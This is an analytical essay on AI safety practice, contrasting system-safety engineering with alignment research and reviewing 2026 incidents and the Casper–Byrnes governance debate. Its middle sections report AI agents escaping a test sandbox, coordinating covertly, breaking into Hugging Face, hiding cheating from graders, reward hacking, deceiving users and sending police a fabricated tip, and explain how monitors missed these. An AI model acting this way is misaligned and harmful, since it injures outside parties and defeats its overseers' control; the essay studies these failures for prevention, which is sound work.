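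A practical example comes from the technology industry, where reliability engineers at large websites agree with managers in advance on how much failure is acceptable. A service that promises to be available 99.9% of the time can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If it uses up that "error budget", the team delays new features. Executives can usually overrule the delay, but they have to explain why afterwards. OpenAI had no such agreement when testers' doubts about GPT-4o conflicted with good A/B results.

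An error budget works well for outages because they are easy to see and can be measured in minutes. Harmful advice is harder to count, and a company may not want to say in advance how much of it would be acceptable. Outages also cost the company money directly. Kroll and colleagues accept that where safety conflicts with a firm's interests, the commitment has to come from outside the firm, for example from regulators.

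### Upstream and downstream safety

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) offers a more conciliatory explanation of the gap between the two fields. Upstream safety concerns a general model before anyone has decided what to use it for. Its practitioners use tests and deliberate attacks to find out what the model can do, such as help make a biological weapon. Downstream safety concerns a particular product in a particular place. For example, a humanoid robot needs a gentle grip in a care home, where frail people may move unpredictably, but in a factory the same robot's most important safeguard may be an off switch for the maintenance crew.

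The supplier and the company each have information that the other needs. In the chatbot example, the supplier can measure how often its model loses track of facts in long conversations. Only the company knows that its app cuts conversations off at 20 messages and that some of its users take warfarin. McDermid and colleagues propose a safety case in linked parts, in which the supplier's evidence about the general model supports the company's argument about its product. Somebody would still have to work out which specific dangers the model's general weaknesses create in the product, and McDermid and colleagues say that this step needs more research.

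McDermid and colleagues note that downstream engineers may aim for less than one dangerous failure in a million hours of operation, while attacks on AI models' safeguards have succeeded tens of per cent of the time. They add that whether this success rate is acceptable depends on what the model is for. They also doubt proposals to rely on one AI's assessment of another, since two models trained on the same data may make the same mistakes, like the two filters with a shared blind spot.

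This division explains some of the apparent neglect, because researchers at a company that sells a general model can't analyse every hospital that might use it. It is a weaker excuse for products such as ChatGPT, where the same company builds the model, runs the app and receives the complaints.

### Objections to hazard analysis

It is hard to say what even ChatGPT is for, because people use it for homework, legal advice, companionship and much else. Khlaaf accepts that nobody can assess the risks of every possible use, and wants companies to define the conditions in which a system is meant to work, as makers of self-driving cars do. Aviation authorities similarly certify particular aircraft designs rather than vehicles in general. But a company that strictly followed Khlaaf's advice would have to stop selling a general assistant or forbid most of what its customers do with it.

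A less drastic answer is to start from losses instead of uses. OpenAI could not have listed every conversation in which a user might become suicidal, but it could have listed the death of a user as a loss and asked what the app should do when warning signs appear. *Beyond Normal Accidents* (2026) argues more generally that engineers can prevent whole classes of accident without predicting every scenario. A ship's designers, for example, can see that passengers need lifeboats without knowing everything that could sink the ship. This approach works best for harms that people can already name, but alignment researchers can't yet clearly describe some of the harms they fear most.

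The second objection is that a model's behaviour is learned. In ordinary software, engineers can trace a fault to a line of code and change it. The design of a learned model, as Khlaaf puts it, "determines only how it learns, not what it learns". Analysts can still ask what would happen if a chatbot failed to send someone to hospital, because that question doesn't depend on why it failed. But they will struggle to explain the failure, and struggle even more to guarantee that the model will follow a rule against it. A company can therefore use hazard analysis to identify what its model must never do, but it may need alignment research to make the model comply, or other safeguards in case it doesn't.

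Soares would probably go further and say that a highly capable model could defeat every other part of the control structure. Barrett and colleagues can't rule that out. They reply that STPA already works for organisations in which one chief executive directs thousands of people who together know far more than the executive does. This is only partly reassuring because, as they acknowledge, AI may differ from people in speed and in how widely it can deceive.

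The third objection is that nobody has shown that STPA reduces accidents involving AI. Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the same scenarios and many more, at lower cost. But they developed the method and promote it, and a longer list of scenarios does not by itself mean fewer accidents. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in an online service. Finding these earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This estimate is encouraging, but it was made with hindsight and concerns the service's reliability.

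System safety in the broader sense has a better record. The US Navy runs a programme called SUBSAFE to ensure that its submarines' hulls are sound. Since the programme began, the Navy has lost one submarine, the *Scorpion*, after cutting safety-critical work from its overhaul to return it to service faster. This record may not carry over to AI, because conditions at sea have changed little since the 1960s, while an AI company may change its product every few weeks.

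Collecting the missing evidence would take fairly little work. Mylius proposes that a company assign one or two people to a single threat, give them a few weeks' training if they need it, and record what they find and how long it takes. A better trial would also have another team study the same product without STPA, seal both teams' findings, and compare them a year later with what went wrong. Companies could get some evidence sooner by analysing past incidents, such as the 2026 failures in test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic, if the analysts didn't already know what had happened.

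The two fields are closer than some of this criticism suggests. Benjamin Hilton, who co-wrote one of the papers on safety cases that Feakins and colleagues criticise, supervised Mylius's project. Some alignment researchers are clearly interested in the method, but their interest doesn't oblige a company to use it before a launch.

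## Test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

An OpenAI test caused serious harm in July 2026, when AI agents under evaluation left their test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. Operational and alignment failures are easier to compare in this case than in most because OpenAI later published a detailed account of what its staff had missed and what its training had taught the models.

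### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have kept it off the internet. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release caused most of the trouble, and GPT-5.6 Sol caused some.

The agents worked out that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks, and tried to cheat by looking for them there. From 11 to 13 July they ran code on 41 of its production machines, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Each agent was assigned its own task, but they helped one another by leaving notes in an internal service they could all reach. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of automated agents carrying out an attack without authorisation. The company found no effect on its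 own products or its customers' data.

### Warnings from May onwards

The break-in followed two months of related incidents inside OpenAI.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 May | During training, an agent whose task needed files it could not reach tried to break into the internal service |
| 12–13 May | Agents began using the service as a message board |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet without permission, and at about this time an internal team noticed both this and the message board |
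| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to ExploitGym |
| 4–6 July | The agents' activity brought the service down, and responders found that agents had taken control of it and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a security incident |
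| 19 July | A security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents with the Hugging Face breach |

The alert on 27 June gave OpenAI a good chance to prevent the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that responders found agents using the message board to move through the network, but the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. The decision was bad but understandable, because agents in ExploitGym are supposed to attack computers, and even a normal run probably triggers security alerts. Staff needed a rule for telling an attack on the practice target from an attack on OpenAI.

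In early July they responded more firmly, taking the service offline, closing the flaws they had found and reporting one to the software's developer. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although one team had seen it in May and the on-call staff in June. The responders treated the outage as a software flaw, but it was also a sign of what the agents were willing to do. The agents were back online within a day of the tests resuming.

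As with ChatGPT's flattering update, people inside OpenAI had noticed the problem, but this did not lead the company to stop. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

Outsiders have had little chance to examine those decisions. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They wanted an independent understanding of how the models behaved, and looked mostly at the period from 7 to 13 July (METR, 2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to cover only those dates. The tests resumed on 7 July, so the period left out the team's observations in May and the decision on 27 June. Most of what the public knows about the organisational failures therefore comes from OpenAI, which is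 still reviewing them.

### Safeguards in research and in products

OpenAI ran the test without its production safeguards, which are the filters, instructions and monitors applied when customers use a model. It did so because it needs to know how well the model can hack before deciding how to protect the public, and a filter that blocks hacking would hide that ability.

But this reason applies to some safeguards much more than to others:

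- Filters that block dangerous requests would have interfered with the test itself.
- Instructions to stay within bounds would probably have interfered much less, since an agent can attack a practice target without leaving the sandbox. In early experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software around Codex, its coding product, could cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of its former level.
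- Codex also has an optional second model that reviews risky actions before they happen. OpenAI found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the runs it checked.

A hundredfold reduction would still leave some attacks. Suppose one run in 20 would attack outside systems without the production instructions. With them, the rate would be one in 2,000, so a company that does 10,000 runs should still expect five attacks. Even one may be enough to cause harm when agents share what they find. The instructions would have been easy to add, but developers would still have needed a secure sandbox.

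OpenAI also had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it used them mainly on employees' use of coding agents and less on research workloads such as training and testing. OpenAI says its current system would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

That claim is plausible, but OpenAI now knows what the monitor needed to find. Paging someone also helps only if they act, and on 27 June an alert had reached the right people without stopping anything. Still, OpenAI had long used this kind of monitoring and did not need a new discovery to use it on a highly capable model during a hacking test.

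The difference in protection fits the earlier argument about commercial incentives. A research model has no customers, so a company can easily treat it as less exposed even when it is more capable than any model on sale. OpenAI's test harmed Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part in it.

### Tasks that no model had solved

ExploitGym contained 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of them despite many attempts. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

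The test's creators say that some of the tasks may be impossible, in which case an agent had no legitimate way to complete them. OpenAI also gave some agents far more time to reason than its products allow. This made matters worse because agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to explore the sandbox and eventually join the message board.

This was a failure of test maintenance. Somebody should have noticed that more than a fifth of the tasks had no successful attempts and checked whether those tasks had solutions. OpenAI had a similar problem in training, where it unintentionally set an impossible task. The agent that tried to break into the internal service on 8 May had to complete a spreadsheet from online documents but had no internet access.

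Removing every unsolved task would have been a mistake, because a test that current models can complete is of little use for assessing the next model. The maintainers need to separate the very hard tasks from the broken ones, for example by requiring each task's writer to supply a working solution. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that each cybersecurity challenge is solvable in principle, because agents that cannot complete a task often look for a way round it (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

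Researchers already had evidence of this danger. Hamin and Edelman, writing for the US standards agency NIST, describe an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic made impossible versions of common tests. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. Cheating also makes test results less accurate, because a model that finds the answers online will appear better at hacking into the practice target than it is.

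The 93% figure doesn't prove that impossible tasks caused the attack. Agents probably spent longer on the hardest tasks, including any that were possible, and that alone would have made them more likely to find the message board. Some agents also discussed tasks that other models had solved. But the figure is so high that checking the tasks would almost certainly have removed much of the pressure to cheat.

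### What training had rewarded

Broken tasks help explain when the agents misbehaved, but not why they broke into another company's systems instead of giving up. OpenAI used its monitoring tools to review millions of past runs and found that training had rewarded similar behaviour.

One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, although the website offered no way to set one. It took control of the computer it was using, changed the time and also received a reward. Each reward made the model somewhat more likely to try such things again.

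OpenAI found that cheating and attempts to exploit the surrounding systems increased over the training runs that produced the main research model. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed about as common, but serious ones, such as those that improperly shared data, became much more frequent. Some models also tried to hide their cheating from the automated graders, but OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. The models wrote openly about their plans in their reasoning.

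So the cause was also an alignment failure, reward hacking. Alignment researchers had known about it since at least 2016, when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* described it. OpenAI patches most of the cases it finds, but says some still get through as its models and training tasks become more complicated.

The operational failure may also have made the alignment failure worse. The research agents that created a new message board on 8 July had been in training while the first board was running. OpenAI thinks that rewards for improvised communication during training probably made the idea more obvious to them. Staff closed the flaws in early July, but that couldn't undo what the model had learned while they were open.

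Anthropic provides experimental evidence that poor maintenance of training tasks can cause this sort of behaviour. It trained a large model on 80 real training environments that allowed cheating, then put it in simulated situations based partly on the summer's incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated outside systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. The experiment shows that flawed tasks can make a model much more dangerous, but it can't show how much they contributed at OpenAI, because the training used an unusually high concentration of flawed tasks and the tests were simulated.

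Fixing those tasks is routine work. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as cheating, broken tasks and faulty settings. It returned them to use only after fixing them. Even so, Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. The work required knowing how rewards shape a model, but it also required people to judge each warning carefully.

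OpenAI describes the Hugging Face incident as an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, persistent agents and messages from other agents. This description understates how often these conditions had appeared. Agents had been using the message board and getting round restrictions since May. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model used material the earlier agents had left behind to regain control of the internal service.

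### What each kind of work could have prevented

OpenAI would probably have prevented this breach if it had stopped ExploitGym on 27 June and kept it off until somebody understood the agents' behaviour. A monitor that ended a run when an agent tried to leave its sandbox would probably have prevented it too. Checking the tasks would have left fewer agents with a reason to try. OpenAI could have done all of this with knowledge it already had, which supports the critics who think operational work gets too little attention.

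It also weakens the argument that people worried about highly capable AI can learn little from accidents such as Uber's fatal crash. One of the most serious known incidents involving such a model had familiar causes: staff misjudged an alert, a test was faulty, and one team did not know what another had seen.

But OpenAI did make an operational fix before the breach, and it failed almost immediately. Responders closed the routes they knew about, and the agents found another, previously unknown flaw. As models get better at finding flaws, companies will have more trouble containing them in a sandbox. This supports Soares's concern about relying on safeguards around a model whose aims are wrong.

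An agent that stopped and reported that its task was impossible would have been safe even in a sandbox with an undiscovered flaw, but nobody can yet train a model to do that reliably. When Anthropic recreated one of its own incidents in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved similarly about 30% of the time. That is progress, but a company relying on better alignment alone would still have been taking a large risk with other people's computers.

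Better operations could have prevented the July 2026 breach more reliably than better alignment training, but mainly by giving OpenAI more time. OpenAI needed to use that time to find out why its agents behaved as they did. Choosing, checking and repairing training tasks is part of both operational safety and alignment research, and it may have been the most valuable work in this case.

### OpenAI's planned changes

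OpenAI's plan covers four areas, and some of the changes are already in place:

- Containment: High-risk agents must run in stronger sandboxes with two independent layers of network protection. OpenAI will also use its own models to look for weaknesses.
- Monitoring: OpenAI wants to monitor the reasoning of every model connected to tools, including during training and testing. Severe warnings will page staff at any hour.
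- Alignment: OpenAI will penalise unsafe behaviour more consistently in training, set thresholds for intervening, and test the alignment of models that it uses only internally.
- Incident response: OpenAI will define which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who can pause a test or allow it to resume.

The new rule for severe warnings may be the most useful change because it makes pausing the default. OpenAI expects teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a warning is false. On 27 June, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody answered the page.

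This will slow researchers down, since some of the tests they stop will turn out to be harmless. If that happens often, staff may start dismissing warnings too quickly, as Anthropic's reviewers did. OpenAI could check for this by regularly planting a real sandbox violation among the alerts and recording how long staff take to stop the run.

OpenAI identified unsolved tasks as a significant factor in the incident, but surprisingly, its plan does not commit to checking that the tasks in a test are solvable. Better monitoring should catch more of the agents that respond badly to an impossible task, but it would be simpler to avoid assigning impossible tasks by accident.

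### Anthropic searches its own records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar problems. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and announced on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems in three incidents. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library, and 15 outside systems installed it.

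In August, while preparing records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident that had gone unnoticed since January. It then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic at first thought the incidents were closer to operational failures, because Claude had been told in all four prompts that it had no internet access, and the models appeared to believe that the real systems were part of a simulation. Anthropic changed its assessment in September, after it altered the evidence in parts of the first three incidents it had found and reran them. When the evidence made it clearer that the outside systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged the possibility of harm more often, but its actions did not meaningfully change unless the evidence was unambiguous, in which case it stopped.

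Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It still thinks that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. Both companies therefore blamed alignment as well as operations, but Anthropic did so only after another month of research. A company that stopped investigating once it had found the faulty setting would have missed the alignment problem.

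The follow-up also showed a weakness in monitors that read a model's reasoning. One set of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that everything was simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably. OpenAI's claim about its own monitoring may well be right, since its agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but the next model may produce a more convincing justification for its actions.

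In the spring, Anthropic had delayed products for operational work, moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and pausing most new features. It later admitted that "what this work missed was evaluations", especially those run by outside partners. The effort had therefore overlooked the setting where its models ran with fewer safeguards.

### The false tip to Philadelphia police

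Anthropic disclosed another group of problems on 9 October. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, and getting round limits on what it could read online. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal real-world effects and were much less severe than those it had reported earlier.

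The best-known case happened on 18 July. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5, a model it already sold to customers, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia had a form for tips to the police. Claude wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the page gave no description of the killer.

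Anthropic had forbidden Claude to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but its instructions "did not rule out form submissions". This omission was careless because a random page may well contain a form that reaches a real person. Anthropic could have blocked submissions or used saved copies of the pages.

Better instructions would have prevented the tip, but the flaws in the instructions don't excuse it. A person asked to try out websites would not normally invent evidence about a murder. Anthropic says that most of the behaviour in its report is a kind of "persistence", in which Claude gets round a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. The company says it is changing Claude's training to make this less likely. Persistence explains the cases in which Claude got round access limits better than it explains the tip, because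 nothing stopped Claude from choosing a harmless task instead.

The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. The police learned about it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", and The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that they criticized the company for taking two months to tell them.

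Most of that delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it. Anthropic told the police nine days later. It could have told them sooner, but better monitoring would have saved far more time. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts may not have included this run, or may have left it out of the results because it was less serious than a break-in.

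Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This protects outsiders from its tests but makes the tests less realistic, because customers still use Claude on live websites, where it may not behave as it does on saved pages. If the suspension lasts too long, Anthropic may learn about some faults from customers instead of testers.

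### How each company found out

Neither company recognised what was happening in time to prevent harm, but they failed in different ways.

| Incident | How the company found out | Time before it knew |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | It investigated an alert about its own systems after Hugging Face had announced a breach | 9 days from the start of the break-in |
| Claude's four break-ins during cybersecurity tests | It searched old transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure | About 7 months for the January case |
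| Claude's false tip to the police | It found the tip in its test logs | 72 days |

OpenAI had working alarms but misjudged what they meant. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a worried customer, whether OpenAI's data was safe. The alert on 19 July concerned attacks on OpenAI's systems that had played no part in the breach. OpenAI made the connection the next day, when staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved elsewhere. Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server, so they might soon have made the connection themselves.

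Anthropic watched its tests less than OpenAI did, so it had less to misjudge. It monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Searching old transcripts can't stop an agent that is still running, but Anthropic deserves credit for doing it without waiting for a victim to complain, and for publishing cases that outsiders might never have discovered. It has also given METR broader access than OpenAI did, including records from outside the period of the incidents.

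OpenAI therefore most needed clearer authority to stop a test, while Anthropic most needed to watch more of its tests live. Both also relied too much on luck in whether the outsiders their models reached could spot a problem. Hugging Face had security staff who could recognise an intrusion, but the Philadelphia police had only a web form and a spam filter. When a company deliberately lets a model use live websites, it could identify the visits as tests and give site owners a contact for reporting problems. That wouldn't help with an agent that had escaped, but it might have let somebody in Philadelphia ask Anthropic about the tip in July.

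## The proposal to put institutions before technical alignment

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their own rules for the tests that went wrong in 2026, and they rewrote those rules themselves afterwards. In *Reframing AI safety as a neverending institutional challenge* (2025), Stephen Casper had already argued that AI safety depends mostly on whether anybody can hold such companies in check. He wants people who worry about AI to put institutions before technical alignment, which goes further than asking them to respect operational work.

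### Casper's premises

By alignment, Casper means getting an AI system to serve the goals of whoever operates it. He argues in four steps that this can't be enough:

1. Transformative AI will probably spread. One coalition could try to monopolise it, but existing power structures are hard to overthrow, and no country managed to dominate the world with nuclear weapons in the 1940s.
2. Once many groups have it, some of them will almost inevitably be malicious or reckless.
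3. A catastrophe could come from the choices of identifiable people, by accident or on purpose. It could also come from systemic effects, which build up through many interactions without any one person causing them.
4. So alignment is sufficient only if no catastrophe comes from systemic effects and the people in control are reliably benevolent and responsible.

He considers both conditions highly uncertain. He adds that better alignment may increase the danger, because it speeds up AI development and gives a malicious operator a more dependable tool.

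None of this shows that institutions should come first, since they may be insufficient too. Casper puts them first because he thinks that if AI causes a catastrophe, the people responsible are very unlikely to have been following the best safety practices of their time. He bases this on the history of wars and engineering disasters. If he is right, inventing better practices will prevent few catastrophes unless somebody also makes people follow them.

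His main analogy is with nuclear technology. Engineers have virtually solved "nuclear alignment", because reactors reliably make energy and bombs reliably destroy cities when their users want them to. But the danger of nuclear war remains, for institutional reasons.

The analogy shows that an obedient technology can be very dangerous. It helps less in deciding whether to work on obedience now, because nuclear engineers had already done that work by the time Casper made the comparison. Unlike the agents in OpenAI's test, a reactor also doesn't look for a way around its operators. One commenter agreed with most of the essay as an account of a dangerous new technology, but objected that it left out the danger the field was founded to tackle, an AI with its own goals.

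Casper attributes the focus on alignment partly to the AI safety community's training. Its members are overwhelmingly technical people who have learned to solve well-posed technical problems, so they look for one. He also thinks the focus suits AI companies, because building an aligned superintelligence could bring them trillions of dollars and enough power to rival democratic governments. This may well explain why alignment got so much attention, but it doesn't show that the attention was misplaced, since technical people would also concentrate on alignment if it were the hardest part of AI safety.

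He proposes three priorities: building governmental capacity, increasing transparency and accountability, and improving disaster preparedness. He names them in one sentence and refers to other work for the details, so the essay is more a ranking than a plan. The events of July 2026 suggest how each could help. A government with enough expertise could have inspected OpenAI's sandbox, a reporting rule could have made the company disclose in May that agents had reached the internet, and an emergency service could have put OpenAI in touch with Hugging Face sooner.

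### Whether researchers think alignment is enough

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, replied under the essay that his colleagues generally don't believe alignment is sufficient. He said that he and Soares often raise non-technical obstacles in public, and that practically every technical researcher he could think of talks about governance and races between companies. He asked who Casper was arguing against, and suggested Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as a possible example.

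*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) fits Byrnes's description. It is about technical ways to prevent large-scale harm but concedes at the start that technical means alone can't deal with mass surveillance or AI that strengthens authoritarian governments.

Casper answered that he cared about what people do, and that large parts of the community act as if alignment were enough, including most people who work on interpretability, deception, or overseeing systems stronger than their overseers. Byrnes called this circular, because anyone who defines the community as people doing technical work will find that it does technical work. His counterexamples included MIRI's move from technical alignment to governance and the creation of METR by Christiano's research centre. Another commenter does technical work because they are most useful there, but directs almost all of their donations towards governance.

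Byrnes is right about the field as a whole. By the estimates given earlier, nearly half of its staff did non-technical work in 2025, so the field doesn't seem to ignore institutions. And people who work on technical alignment can still believe that somebody has to work on institutions too.

Casper said in a later comment that he was addressing a specific audience, such as the leading companies and their allies. His argument is stronger when applied to them, because companies published little on policy and the founders of OpenAI's Superalignment team called their problem fundamentally one of machine learning. But those founders also wrote that managing the risks would require new institutions.

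### Whether better alignment is necessary

Byrnes also argued that alignment is necessary, though other things are too. Without it, he wrote, developers will end up with a recipe for "summoning more and more powerful demons" that don't care whether people live or die. He predicted that more people would then get hold of the recipe, and that using it would be very profitable until the demons revolted.

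Byrnes uses an example from virology to explain why safety methods are worth inventing even if some people won't use them. Laboratories at biosafety level 4, the strictest level, are built for the most dangerous viruses. Byrnes complains that the Wuhan Institute of Virology still studies potential pandemic viruses at level 2, but he doesn't conclude that inventing level 4 was a waste of time. He wants one group to make level 4 cheap and easy to use, another to press laboratories to use it, and a third to argue against research whose risks outweigh its benefits.

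He applies the same reasoning to superintelligence. If people build it, they will need adequate safety practices, and everyone who matters will have to follow them. This bears on Casper's ranking. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance that adequate practices exist is 90%, and the chance that everyone follows them is 20%. The chance of getting both is 0.9 × 0.2 = 18%. Raising the chance of compliance by ten percentage points would increase that to 27%, while raising the chance of adequate practices by ten points would increase it only to 20%. If the two starting figures were swapped, the technical work would be worth more. So much of the disagreement is about whether practices or compliance is further behind.

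Casper thinks the technical side is well ahead. He told Byrnes that people are more likely than not "already sufficiently good" at alignment. Byrnes replied that this was a coherent position but deserved its own essay, separate from the claim that governance is going badly. Casper later said he was glad level 4 laboratories exist, and that he objected to focusing on alignment solutions out of proportion to their usefulness, not to the solutions themselves.

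The 2026 incidents are strong evidence against the idea that alignment is already good enough. Claude Mythos 5 was usually willing to do severe harm when Anthropic recreated one of its incidents, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it deceived users. Nobody had asked these models to deceive anyone or attack strangers' computers.

Casper's expectation about best practice was more accurate. OpenAI ran its hacking test without the safeguards it used in products, and staff let the test continue after an alert. But this assessment may reflect hindsight, since investigators can find a neglected precaution after almost any accident. Judging the expectation fairly would require a list of best practices written before the accident, and in July 2026 companies were still working out what such a list should contain for agents under test.

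### Whether the challenge ever ends

Another commenter rejected the word "neverending" and expected one pivotal period of a few decades at most, during which humanity would hand control to successors such as AI systems or people with enhanced intelligence. In the commenter's view, these successors would be clever enough to overcome most of today's coordination problems, but whether they shared human preferences would depend heavily on technical work.

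Casper connected this with the idea that a small regime will take over the world, which he thinks unlikely, and warned that people can use such views to justify harmful actions. The commenter replied that this wasn't the claim, and argued that institutions had already changed with the internet and the spread of democracy and would change again with much greater intelligence. Casper apologised for seeming to suggest that the commenter wanted humanity to lose control, but he didn't address whether intelligence solves coordination problems.

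In the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, David Krueger imagines everybody waking up a thousand times smarter. Many people would probably start exploiting flaws in laws and norms that they aren't smart enough to exploit now. Alignment doesn't solve this problem, because AI that obeys its users might produce something like anarchy, and AI that obeys its developer would concentrate power in one company.

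Krueger also describes a "ditch of danger". Nobody has a reason to deploy a badly aligned system, but a fairly well aligned one is useful enough to sell and still not trustworthy. His example is a system that would earn its developer a billion dollars and has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With about eight billion people alive, the expected death toll is 8,000. The developer's own risk of dying is one in a million, lower than that of a parachute jump. A smarter developer would understand this better but would still be the one who gets the money.

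So greater intelligence may solve the problems that come from ignorance but leave many that come from conflicting interests. Casper's ranking also doesn't depend on the challenge lasting forever. A government that has only 20 years needs inspectors just as much, and sooner. The commenter's point about successors is a stronger objection, because if people hand over control, they can't rely on later institutions to correct successors with the wrong aims.

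### Whether safety is a property of a model

To support his case, Casper cites Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argued in their March 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property* that whether an output is dangerous usually depends on information the model doesn't have. A phishing email may contain only a reminder that a deadline is close and a request to open a link. The malicious part is the linked page, which the model has no access to. A model that refused to write any such email would also have to refuse ordinary business messages.

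They make similar points about disinformation, since a propagandist can ask for an accurate summary of the news and add the misleading context afterwards. From this Narayanan and Kapoor draw several recommendations:

- Most defences against misuse should be outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses.
- People deciding whether to release a model should ask how much risk it adds to that from existing models and other technology.
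- Attacking a model to find its faults should serve as early warning of what criminals will soon be able to do.
- Outsiders should lead that work. A developer that built the best possible hacking tool around its model might have to admit that it was releasing something dangerous which it couldn't fix.

The essay's scope is narrower than its title suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly discuss misuse, and think the argument applies less strongly to accidents and reward hacking. They also allow exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children.

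Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or setting around it, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that aligning models is useful, so the two sides are closer than their titles suggest.

Who can prevent a harm depends partly on who has the necessary information. An email provider can see where a link leads, and the makers of a medical chatbot know which drugs their patients take. But when an agent finds that its task is impossible, it may be the only one in a position to stop before it attacks a server, so its dispositions matter a great deal. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had no malicious user, and METR's investigation, as quoted by Großmann, describes one agent that reasoned that the attack was "outside intended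 scope" and carried on.

Agents also weaken the argument about phishing, because an agent that both writes the email and builds the fraudulent page has the context that a chatbot lacked. But a criminal can still give the two jobs to separate agents, so email scanners remain necessary.

### Whether technical safety research is always helpful

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argues that in every area of technical research, whether the work is helpful depends on who uses it. A company can use an obedient model to help write the code for an unsafe one. Tools for understanding a model's internals help developers build the next model faster. A truthful model can answer questions from someone building something dangerous.

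Critch doesn't conclude that researchers should avoid all work that speeds AI up. He was happy that OpenAI released GPT-4 quickly, because it helped the public face what was coming. He wants technical researchers to form an explicit "social model", an account of who will receive their ideas and what those people will do with them. He admits he has no simple method for forming one.

A commenter objected that a researcher may not need a social model. If an AI that nobody knows how to direct is much more likely to destroy the world than one that obeys the wrong people, then work on making AI obedient is worth doing on average, whoever uses it. This is a good reply, but it depends on an estimate of how the wrong people would behave, which is itself a simple social model.

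Critch's advice is easier to apply than Casper's ranking because it concerns one project at a time. Researchers working on RLHF in 2018, for example, could have asked which companies would copy it and how quickly they would release products. Christiano considered such questions in his later defence. Asking them beforehand might not have changed his decision, but others could have challenged his forecast while it still mattered.

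### Harm from systems that work as intended

Casper's third step is vague about systemic effects, and Großmann describes them more specifically. The most useful of the three claims described earlier for Casper's argument is that aligned systems can still cause harm together.

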